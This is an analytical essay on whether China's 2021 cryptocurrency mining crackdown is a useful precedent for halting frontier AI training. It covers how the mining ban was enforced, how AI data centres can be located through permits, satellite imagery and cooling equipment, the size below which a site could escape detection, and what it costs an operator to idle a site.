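# Why cryptocurrency mining crackdowns understate the difficulty of halting frontier AI training

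## What mining crackdowns achieved and what halting AI training would mean

Cryptocurrency mining means running computers to earn digital money such as Bitcoin. Frontier AI training is the computation that produces the most capable AI models of the day. From the outside the two look much alike, since both run thousands of chips in long, windowless buildings with enough power lines for a town. Some governments have banned mining, and in 2021 China, then the world's largest mining country, shut most of its mines within a few months. These crackdowns are a precedent for people who think AI development may one day have to stop, or who worry that a government might try to stop it. How useful the precedent is depends on how each industry works and on what counts as stopping.

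### How mining works

Computers around the world, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts by holding copies of a shared ledger called the blockchain. Roughly every ten minutes, one miner adds a new block of transactions to the ledger and receives newly issued bitcoins. Under a rule called proof of work, that miner is the first to find a number that passes a test, and the only known way to find one is trial and error.

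The test uses a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any data into a number that looks random. Bitcoin's hash function has 2^256 possible results. The miner applies it to a summary of the new block combined with a guess, then checks whether the result is below a target, T. Each guess succeeds with probability about T/2^256, so a win takes about 2^256/T guesses on average. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the Bitcoin software recalculates T from how quickly recent blocks arrived, so that blocks keep arriving every ten minutes however many machines take part.

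The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), a quarterly estimate from the mining-services company Luxor, put the whole network at about 940 EH/s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a block takes about 5.6 × 10^23 guesses.

Each mining guess is independent of the ones before it, so a machine that has run for a year without a reward is no closer to one than a machine plugged in this morning. A mine that loses power for a week therefore loses a week's income and little else. The machines also work independently of one another, so a thousand spread across ten barns do the same work as a thousand in one hall. Most miners join a mining pool, a service that gathers guesses from many members and shares out the rewards, but the pool only makes their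 income steadier.

This makes it hard to damage the network by shutting down part of it. If 38% of the machines vanish, blocks come about every sixteen minutes until the software lowers the mining difficulty, after which each surviving machine earns about 60% more bitcoin. *A Chinese province powered 8% of all Bitcoin mining* (Barrett, 2021) quoted Whit Gibbs, the head of a mining-services firm, as saying that a sudden drop in hashrate does no real harm to Bitcoin as a whole, because the miners who stay online take over the lost work and the income. Bitcoin had just kept running through such a drop in April 2021, when a flood at a coal mine caused a blackout in four counties of Xinjiang, in China's far west, that by Barrett's figure took 35% of the world's hashrate offline.

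Ordinary computers stopped being competitive at Bitcoin mining long ago. Miners now use machines built around ASICs, chips that can do only Bitcoin's guessing task. Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* that because these machines have no other use, an owner who gets a closure order has to move them to another jurisdiction and bear the downtime during the move.

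### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what the function does. Training is the process of finding good weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict each next fragment in a batch of text, measures the error, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it. The developer then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. A frontier training run goes through many thousands of batches over weeks or months. It uses thousands of AI chips (processors for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs), and the largest runs use tens of thousands or more.

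Unlike mining chips, the chips in an AI training run depend on one another. No single chip can hold a frontier model or process the data in a reasonable time, so engineers divide both among many chips, which exchange results at every step over very fast links. Usually, no chip can start the next step until the others have finished. Each step also builds on all the earlier ones, whereas Bitcoin guesses are independent. A power cut could in principle destroy months of work, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's full state from which training can resume.

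Training produces a file of weights. Developers usually train the model further to make it useful as an assistant or an agent, and after that anyone who has the file can run it. Running a trained model, called inference, takes far fewer chips than training it, although a company with many customers runs many copies at once and may fill whole data centers with them. The same AI chips can do both training and inference.

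AI chips are therefore less tied to one purpose than mining machines are, and China's ban offers a little evidence on whether that matters. Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, still relied on miners with GPUs in 2021. Ju and colleagues compared how evenly miners shared the production of blocks on the two networks before and after the ban. Relative to Ethereum, Bitcoin's Shannon entropy, a measure of evenness, fell by about 0.21 bits from around 3.7 and took more than six months to recover. Because the study measured how concentrated mining was, not how much of it took place, it supports only the modest conclusion that a network of flexible chips withstood the same shock better than a network of single-purpose ones. Flexible chips also don't make a training cluster equally flexible, because ten thousand GPUs scattered across different places cannot easily do the work of ten thousand in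 one hall.

### How China closed its mines

China's share of world mining was already falling before the authorities cracked down. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, reports figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance showing that China's share of global hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Miners were also used to moving at a few weeks' notice. Every year, many took their machines from coal-powered Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower there is cheap, and then moved them back. During the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of the Chinese total rose from 14.9% to 61.1%.

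Inner Mongolia, which had about 8% of global hashrate, acted first. It was the only region to miss Beijing's 2019 energy targets, and its leaders had been reprimanded. According to Barrett, the regional government took preferential electricity rates away from 21 of its 30 mines in August 2020, then banned all of them in March 2021 and gave the operators two months to leave. Da Hongfei, the founder of a Chinese blockchain platform, told Barrett that this was "primarily an isolated incident".

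That guess proved wrong about three weeks later. On 21 May (the date given in Fortune, 2021), a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour". According to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*, the cabinet had never targeted mining before. The reasons for the crackdown were financial stability and the country's energy and carbon goals.

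The provinces followed in June. Forkast's *Hashrate drops as Chinese crypto mining ban extended to more provinces* cites local media reports that officials in Xinjiang told the companies in Zhundong, a mining hub, to stop by 2 p.m. on 9 June. That week, the northwestern province of Qinghai ordered every existing mine to close and ruled out new ones, according to Caixin's *Qinghai Province Orders Closure of All Cryptocurrency Mines* (2021).

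Lists of provincial "bans" make the campaign against mining look more uniform than it was. Barrett (2021), in *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining*, reported that several outlets announced a ban in Yunnan, then withdrew the story after deciding that the government notice behind it was fake. The province's energy bureau had only told officials to deal with mines that bypassed the state grid by buying power directly from generating stations. Yet The China Project's *China’s private cryptocurrency sector effectively quashed after Sichuan mining ban* lists Yunnan, between Xinjiang and Sichuan, among the regions that announced crackdowns.

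Sichuan is the best-documented case. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*, the province's planning commission and energy bureau told electricity companies on 18 June to "screen, clean up and terminate" mining by 20 June. They named 26 firms that the local branch of the State Grid, the national utility, had to close. The South China Morning Post reported that all suppliers also had to investigate their customers, cut off any miners they found, and report the results before 25 June. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2021), officials promised a "dragnet-style investigation", and a former miner told the AFP news agency that they had "closed everything". The South China Morning Post reported that Anhui, Henan and Gansu then gave similar orders.

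National rules came only after all this. On 24 September the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, banned new mining projects, forbade power generators to supply miners, and made the ban on new projects a criterion for judging how well governments save energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The same day, the central bank and nine other departments declared all business with virtual currencies illegal, as Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation on virtual currency trading, speculation* (2021) reported. The planning agency's notice also barred mining under the name of a data center and required local governments to set a timetable for phasing out existing projects, according to Global Times (2021). That requirement implies that the planners knew some projects were still running in late September.

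The ban was a series of orders, so writers date it differently. Ju and colleagues use 15 May 2021, the Cambridge researchers use June, and others use the September notices.

### How much mining stopped, and for how long

Anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's hashrate from the difficulty target and the pace of new blocks, but locating it is much harder. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance explains in its *Methodology* that partner pools sorted their members' internet addresses by country and passed on the totals. The three or four pools that took part together had between 32% and 38% of global hashrate, and most had once been headquartered in China. A miner who connects through a VPN or a proxy server, which relays traffic from an address somewhere else, is counted in the wrong country.

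Hashrate Index, Luxor's data service, instead combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of their firmware (built-in software), according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) gives the Hashrate Index estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025. For the months after the ban, the main source is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

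| Date | China's share of global hashrate | China's hashrate | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | | Rauchs |
| July and August 2021 | about 0% | about 0 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s (calculated from the US figures) | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
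| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.05% | about 145 EH/s | Miner Weekly |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | about 115 EH/s | Philpot |

The zero recorded for China is the most quoted number in this history and the least reliable. Miners could not plausibly have built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining in a single month, and the Cambridge researchers do not believe they did. They think many Chinese miners probably never stopped, but spent the summer behind foreign proxies, then grew more confident and returned to Chinese ones, which are faster (a block that arrives late may earn nothing). The map gives this explanation some support. In August 2021 it placed 4.68% of world mining in Ireland and 4.48% in Germany, although Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, saw little or no evidence of growing activity in either country. By January 2022, with China back on the map, those shares had dropped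 to 1.97% and 3.06%.

The ban still caused a large shutdown. Proxies cannot disguise the network's total hashrate, which fell by 38% in June 2021, according to Rauchs, with a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June. Rauchs takes the fall to match China's entire share just before the ban. But if that share was still 46%, as it was in April, and nothing changed in other countries, then about four-fifths of Chinese capacity shut down. That is close to the 90% that the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported at the time. The ban therefore stopped roughly 80% to 90% of the Chinese industry within weeks.

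Mining later returned to China. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (November 2025) cited the Hashrate Index figure of 14% and an estimate of 15% to 20% from the analytics firm CryptoQuant. The table's figures of 21% and 14% come from different methods, so the drop between them does not establish a trend. Sales figures, which do not rely on internet addresses, are better evidence of the return. Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024; an unnamed source told Reuters that the share exceeded half in the second quarter of 2025. Weak American sales, which Canaan blamed on tariffs, account for only part of that rise.

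A country's share of global mining can also hide growth in its output. Cambridge's figures for the United States suggest that the whole network ran at about 150 EH/s at the start of 2021, so China's 46% share in April came to roughly 70 EH/s. Philpot estimates that Chinese machines now run at about 115 EH/s, which would mean they make more guesses under the ban than before it. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so the miners may not be using more power than they did. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) found that the ban lowered China's total electricity use by 0.59%. Even so, Philpot's estimate indicates that the state did not wipe out the industry.

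Miners told Reuters that mining returned because Xinjiang produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere, and somebody will always want to make money from the surplus. Local governments had also overbuilt data centers. The supply of machines never stopped because China's ban on mining doesn't cover the design, manufacture and sale of mining machines, as Canaan pointed out. Liu Honglin, the founder of a law firm, told Reuters, "You simply cannot stop such activities completely."

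Enforcement also continues in bursts. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported in December 2025 that miners in Xinjiang had switched off at least 400,000 machines, or about 100 EH/s, during a central government inspection. One source said many stopped voluntarily after investigators went after operators who had been advertising their mines on social media. These figures come from industry sources and are hard to reconcile with later estimates. A loss of 100 EH/s would have been about two-thirds of all Chinese mining, yet Philpot's estimate for March 2026 is 120 EH/s, only 25 EH/s below that of the previous autumn. Either most of the machines were running again within three months, or the first reports exaggerated, or the estimates are slow to reflect sudden closures. Philpot attributes part of the decline over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang.

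### From mining to AI

Few writers have directly compared cryptocurrency mining with AI training, and there is no standard statement of the argument from one to the other. The argument would naturally run as follows. In a few weeks, a government closed most of a mining industry that had nearly half of the world's capacity, against the interests of owners with a lot of money at stake. It did so largely through its power over electricity. AI training also depends on large buildings with large power connections, so a government that wanted to could close it as well.

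The resemblance between mining and AI computing is substantial. Publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot, and some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue that way. In places, the AI data center stands on the site of the mine and uses its power connection. But Ethan Vera, chief operating officer of Luxor, told Philpot that miners "can power down in an instant when supply is tight" and that the AI capacity replacing them cannot yet do that. Luxor sells services to miners, so Vera has a reason to praise them, but his point is consistent with how proof of work operates. Each guess is independent of earlier ones, so a machine loses little by stopping. Vera was talking about short pauses to help the grid, though, and his remark bears more on what an operator would lose by stopping than on whether a government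 could force it to stop.

A bigger difficulty is that what it means to "close" an operation depends on the aim. The Chinese authorities wanted less energy use, less carbon and less financial risk inside China. A mining machine moved to Texas no longer used power from Chinese coal, so its departure served their purpose. Somebody who wants to stop a frontier training run because of what the finished model could do gains nothing if the same model appears six months later in another country. A shutdown of AI training can have four different aims, which are to interrupt a run, to keep it stopped, to keep it from moving, and to control the model already made. The mining bans provide evidence on the first three, and they were less successful at each than at the one before.

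China was good at interrupting mining. An interruption stops work at one site and lasts only as long as somebody withholds power or permission. Sichuan interrupted a great many sites at once with two days' notice and the cooperation of the utilities. These shutdowns didn't depend on what the chips were computing, so they are good evidence that a determined government can make large, known, grid-connected computing sites go dark. Whether a government would be as determined against AI companies is a separate question, since mines brought provinces little besides some revenue.

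The crackdowns have had mixed results in keeping mining stopped. Most of the big Chinese mines that closed in June 2021 appear to have stayed closed or left the country, but a smaller covert industry grew up in remote places with spare power. Miner Weekly could not establish where in China the current hashrate is, and reported only rumors of police raids in Xinjiang. Harper mentions favoritism toward operators close to the Communist Party as one reason pockets of mining survive. Venezuela has gone further with such favoritism. Its government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, while Philpot's estimate of the country's hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s, most likely because the state does most of the mining itself. An energy planner can tolerate such exceptions because each closed mine saves electricity even if others keep running.

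China made no visible attempt to stop mining from moving abroad. Inner Mongolia told its miners to leave, and neither of Xinhua's reports on the September notices mentions any limit on taking machines out of the country. Many went to the United States and Kazakhstan. By 21 December 2021 the network had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s. This is the most awkward part of the precedent for AI policy. A halt, unlike an interruption, lasts and covers every actor able to finish an equivalent run. Bitcoin mining never stopped worldwide, so the ban cannot serve as an example of a halt. That was not a failure of the Chinese policy, which had a different aim, but it means the ban does not show how well a government that seriously tried to prevent relocation would do.

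Controlling models that already exist has no real equivalent in mining. The nearest thing mining has to a finished product is the coin, which the Chinese authorities dealt with separately through trading rules. Coins earned before the ban stayed on the blockchain, but a coin does nothing by itself and doesn't enable its owner to mine. If a developer finishes a model before a halt order arrives, closing the data center prevents the next model, but anyone with a copy of the finished model's weights can still run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Even an unfinished training run can leave a usable model, because a late checkpoint works like a weaker version of the final one. To control existing models, a government would have to find the copies and monitor the places that could run them, which the officials who cut the power to Sichuan's mines never had to do.

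## Finding the sites

Sichuan had to find its cryptocurrency mines before it could close them, and electricity suppliers did much of that work. A government that wanted to stop frontier AI training would have an easier search, because the sites are enormous and a handful of companies own most of the chips. That advantage shrinks as sites get smaller, though, and an inspector who finds a site still doesn't know what its chips are computing.

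### How big the sites are

Malaysia's raids on illegal mines show how small a mine can be. Mining is legal there, but many miners steal their electricity by bypassing the meter or tapping a power line. In July 2026 the deputy home minister told parliament that authorities had seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) also reports the minister's total. The average is about 25 machines per raid. That same month, police in Johor state found 71 machines at four premises, or about 18 at each, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

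None of these reports gives the machines' power use, but a recent model draws roughly 3.5 kW, close to the 3.25 kW per machine implied by Harper's figures for Xinjiang (400,000 machines and 1.3 GW). If each machine draws 3.5 kW, a typical Malaysian raid shuts off a little under 90 kW. The true figure is probably lower, since illegal miners often buy old machines that big mines have discarded.

The largest AI sites use far more power than the raided mining sites. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, estimates how much electricity each AI site can supply to its computing hardware. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), it put Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city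 of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to compare these sites with mining operations. A one-gigawatt campus draws as much power as the machines from more than 11,000 Malaysian raids. All the machines Malaysia seized in over four years would use about a quarter of New Carlisle's capacity.

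That ratio exaggerates the difference between the two industries, because it compares hidden mines with the world's largest AI sites. Legal mines can be large too. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 American mining sites in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), and estimated the maximum power use of 101 of them at a total of 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each. Two mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, could each need up to 500 MW, and would be easy to find.

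The more important difference is how small a site can be and still be worth running. A miner with 25 machines earns as much per guess as a miner with 25,000, so miners under pressure can spread their machines among shophouses and apartments. The German broadcaster DW reported that police in Thailand found dozens of machines in abandoned houses near Bangkok. But 25 AI chips cannot train a frontier model in any useful time. As long as a frontier run needs tens of thousands of closely linked chips, the developer needs a large site, although engineers are working on ways to spread a run over several sites.

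### Who owns the chips

A government looking for AI chips could start with a short list of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. Malaysian authorities have no such list for illegal cryptocurrency mining. They uncovered some 14,000 sites in five years and, by ChinaTechNews's count, arrested only one person for every 120 machines they seized.

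The ownership estimates draw on what chipmakers and their customers tell investors, along with analysts' figures and press reports. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. The method works well only for giant companies with public accounts. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a sizable minority of the capacity is labeled "Other", and the estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.

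OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. This hardly matters for a search, since the cloud company knows where its buildings are, but it means the company controlling access to a site is often not the one training models there.

### What gives a large site away

Small mines are usually found because they steal electricity. A mining machine draws the same power day and night, and the Malaysian utility notices when a neighborhood uses far more than it pays for. Neighbors notice too. In January 2026, police in the state of Perlis seized 259 machines from seven premises after the public reported power disruptions (The Sun Daily, *Police bust illegal bitcoin mining, seize RM958,000 in equipment*, 2026).

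A large AI site leaves a trail long before it draws any power. The developer must request a grid connection, and some grid operators publish the large requests they receive. Local governments require building, water and air-quality permits. Epoch AI finds air-quality permits especially useful because the applications list the number and capacity of a data center's emergency diesel generators. Applications often include the address, the owner's name and blueprints as well. Gas turbines also need an air permit, so a campus that generates its own power still leaves a record. Companies also announce their sites, promote them on social media and sign tax agreements with counties. Hundreds of people know about a project of this size because they work on it.

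Satellite images show much of the rest. Free, low-resolution images show cleared land and new roofs. In sharper ones, Epoch AI's researchers look for a combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a substation. A huge building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

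Searchers can find data centers with little initial information. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers knew only that some were in Madison County. They scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Another time, while looking for part of a Meta campus in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

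The cooling equipment even allows a rough measurement of the computing inside, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from the number and size of its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computing hardware, and the overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. An estimate based on the water flow listed in a permit was almost the same. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the method's results were 77% to 118% of it. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors could in principle reach a factor of two.

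These methods have gaps. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Researchers also disagree about how useful satellite images are. The Federation of American Scientists' study describes an argument by AI computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. According to the study, satellites can't see chips through a roof, but their images offer an independent check on what companies claim. In its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the announcements did not always match the construction on the ground.

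The public record is also much thinner outside the United States. Of the 86 sites that Epoch AI had cataloged by September 2026, only three are in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes the low count to the limits of open sources. Outsiders can still analyze some sites there. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, the first region to expel its miners, and put the center's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's page *AI data centers*.

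Outsiders with no power to demand answers did all of this work. A government could order utilities to hand over their lists of large customers, as Sichuan did, or ask chipmakers where they delivered. But it has to be willing to use that power. When the United States tried to count its mines, the EIA instead built its list from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' answers to letters from members of Congress. It complained that miners are hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers and that they move in search of cheaper power. Truthout adds that smaller mines often need no local permit.

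The agency estimated from global figures that American Bitcoin mining used 25 to 91 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, while the sites it knew of added up to about 70. Those sites could therefore account for nearly all American mining, or the agency could have missed a good deal of it. In January 2024 the EIA got emergency clearance for a mandatory monthly survey that would have reduced this uncertainty, but it later discontinued the survey. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

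### Where detection breaks down

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how small an AI site would have to be to escape notice. It considers proposals for international agreements that would put all large collections of AI chips under supervision. Such an agreement has to stop supervised sites from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go to supervised sites, and find existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the permitted size of a site gets smaller.

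Koopmanschap and Barten start with an inventory of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15% of them at sites in its catalog. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million had Chinese owners and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden site.

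The 20.2 million figure counts H100-equivalents sold through 2025, not individual chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip can count as several. The 15% figure reflected the search's progress at the time, not the most it could find. Epoch AI says the catalog covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 and 46% by 3 December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79% for the later estimate. The team concentrates on the largest sites and acknowledges that data centers under 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a lot of capacity.

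The upper bound on hidden sites is a million H100-equivalents, about what the world's biggest campuses have today. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. The inventory alone therefore cannot rule out a secret site as large as any known one. Such a site is implausible because somebody would have to hide a gigawatt of cooling equipment.

The second half of the analysis follows the cooling equipment down in size.

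| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Where else the same equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

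A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't stand out in this way, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container.

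Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. The evidence for that threshold is thin. It comes from a classifier, a program that sorts images, which Joshua Clymer released in 2025. In its test, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it cannot show where in that range the program starts to succeed, and four misses cannot establish that small sites are undetectable. The results for large sites also do not show how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake, which matters a great deal in a search of a whole country.

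Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open-source analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished capabilities. The cooling data in the table, which come from separate sources, are at least consistent with the classifier's results. The 10 MW line is best taken as the size above which an owner cannot count on going unnoticed.

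Whether that is good enough depends on what a site just under the line could do. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for frontier training. If a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents ran at 40% of that speed, a training run of 10^27 operations, the ceiling in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would take

10^27 ÷ (10,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

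or about four years. A developer that slow would fall hopelessly behind, so for runs of this size the satellites are good enough. The margin is getting smaller, however, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and because chips keep improving. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. If both trends hold, each megawatt at the leading sites supports roughly 40% more computing every year.

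All of this is harder when an owner tries to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they do not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They have not studied concealment closely and consider this range very uncertain. A site at the top of the range could finish the same run of 10^27 operations in about five months. Other ways of searching help only a little. The chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building, so outside network traffic is a weak clue at best. Sensors that pick up noise or vibration have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a country. Informants may be more valuable, although a small site has fewer employees who could talk.

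A typical Malaysian raid shuts off a bit less than 100 kW, which corresponds to the smallest site in the table, where Koopmanschap and Barten see no distinctive sign from the outside. Yet the authorities found thousands of such mines, mainly because the miners were stealing electricity, which leaves a gap in the utility's accounts. A small AI site that paid its bills would leave no such gap. Nobody knows how many mines the Malaysian authorities have missed, so the raids are not evidence that a government can find nearly all small sites, even when the operators steal electricity.

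### Telling training from other work

A government could not identify AI data centers from utility records alone. These sites draw a large, almost constant load around the clock, but so do smelters, chip factories and paper mills. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 137 cryptocurrency mining sites counted by the EIA could cause confusion too, because a large mine and an AI data center use power in much the same way. Satellite images can rule out the smelters and paper mills. Telling a mine from an AI site may take company records or a visit, particularly where one is being converted into the other.

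Once inspectors find a site, mining is easier to identify than frontier AI training. Police who find mining machines know what they were used for, because the machines can do only one thing. AI chips, however, may be training a frontier model, answering users' questions, choosing advertisements or running jobs for a company that rented them for the week. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably brought the total to less than half. That total covers everything these developers do, including research and inference, so frontier training runs account for only part of it.

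The contracts that would show who is using a site are often secret, and tenants can share a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division, the coding-tool maker Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, and nobody can see from the outside which of them is training a model on a given day. A government that wanted to stop only the training would need the owner's records or inspectors inside the building. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed rely on such measures, including tamper-resistant cameras and a requirement that developers rerun parts of their declared work for inspectors to check. Without that access, the government could close the whole site, but this would also stop everything else its tenants were running there.

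## What it costs to switch a site off

After finding a site, a government has to decide whether closing it is worth the money. A cryptocurrency mine and an AI data center can draw the same amount of electricity, but an idle day costs the AI site's owner roughly thirty times as much. That ratio combines separate figures for the two industries and depends on several assumptions.

### What a mine earns

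Miners track their income with the hashprice, the revenue they can expect each day from one petahash per second (PH/s), which is a thousandth of an EH/s. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula:

hashprice = (new bitcoins + fees per block) × blocks per day ÷ network hashrate × bitcoin price

On 30 November 2026, the world's bitcoin miners were earning about 453 bitcoins a day. At $58,918 per bitcoin, the whole industry was earning $26.7 million a day, or about $25.70 per petahash per second (PH/s) of computing power.

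The other number needed is how much hashrate a megawatt can run. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, gives the specifications of a recent machine, Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP, which makes 270 trillion guesses (terahashes) per second and draws 3,645 watts. The rest is division:

3,645 watts ÷ 270 terahashes per second = 13.5 joules per terahash

1,000,000 watts ÷ 13.5 joules per terahash ≈ 74,000 terahashes per second = 74 PH/s

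74 PH/s × $25.93 per PH/s per day ≈ $1,920 per megawatt per day

The $25.93 is the hashprice on 29 November, a record low at the time. At that price, a gigawatt of these machines would bring in about $1.9 million a day and use $1.2 million of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner doesn't have to buy that electricity while the machines are off, so an idle day costs about $720,000. This assumes that every machine runs at its rated performance and that all the power reaches the machines, with none used for cooling.

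The result depends heavily on the hashprice. Harper, Dorey and colleagues (2026) report in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* that it rose from $31.63 to $39.33 during August 2026. On 6 December, Belov found a spot reading of $19.04, at which an idle day for the same gigawatt would cost only $210,000. Switching off older machines can cost nothing. Bitmain's S19K Pro needs 23 joules per terahash, so even at a hashprice of $25.93 its power costs slightly more than it earns, and its owner saves money by switching it off.

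### What an AI site has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Scaling up his example of a 200-megawatt campus gives $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $11 billion for the buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information.

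Rents for complete AI sites are harder to pin down than hashprices, because public contracts often give a total without the capacity it pays for. It is more reliable to calculate what the owner must earn to break even. Suppose the computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty. The equipment then loses $5.6 billion of value a year and the rest $0.65 billion, or $17.1 million a day together. If financing costs 6.58% a year, the yield on the bonds for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, the $41 billion investment adds $7.4 million a day. With electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, a new site has to bring in about $25.7 million a day, nearly as much as all the world's Bitcoin miners earned on 30 November.

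| One gigawatt of | Revenue per megawatt per day | Loss from one idle day | Loss from 30 idle days |
|---|---|---|---|
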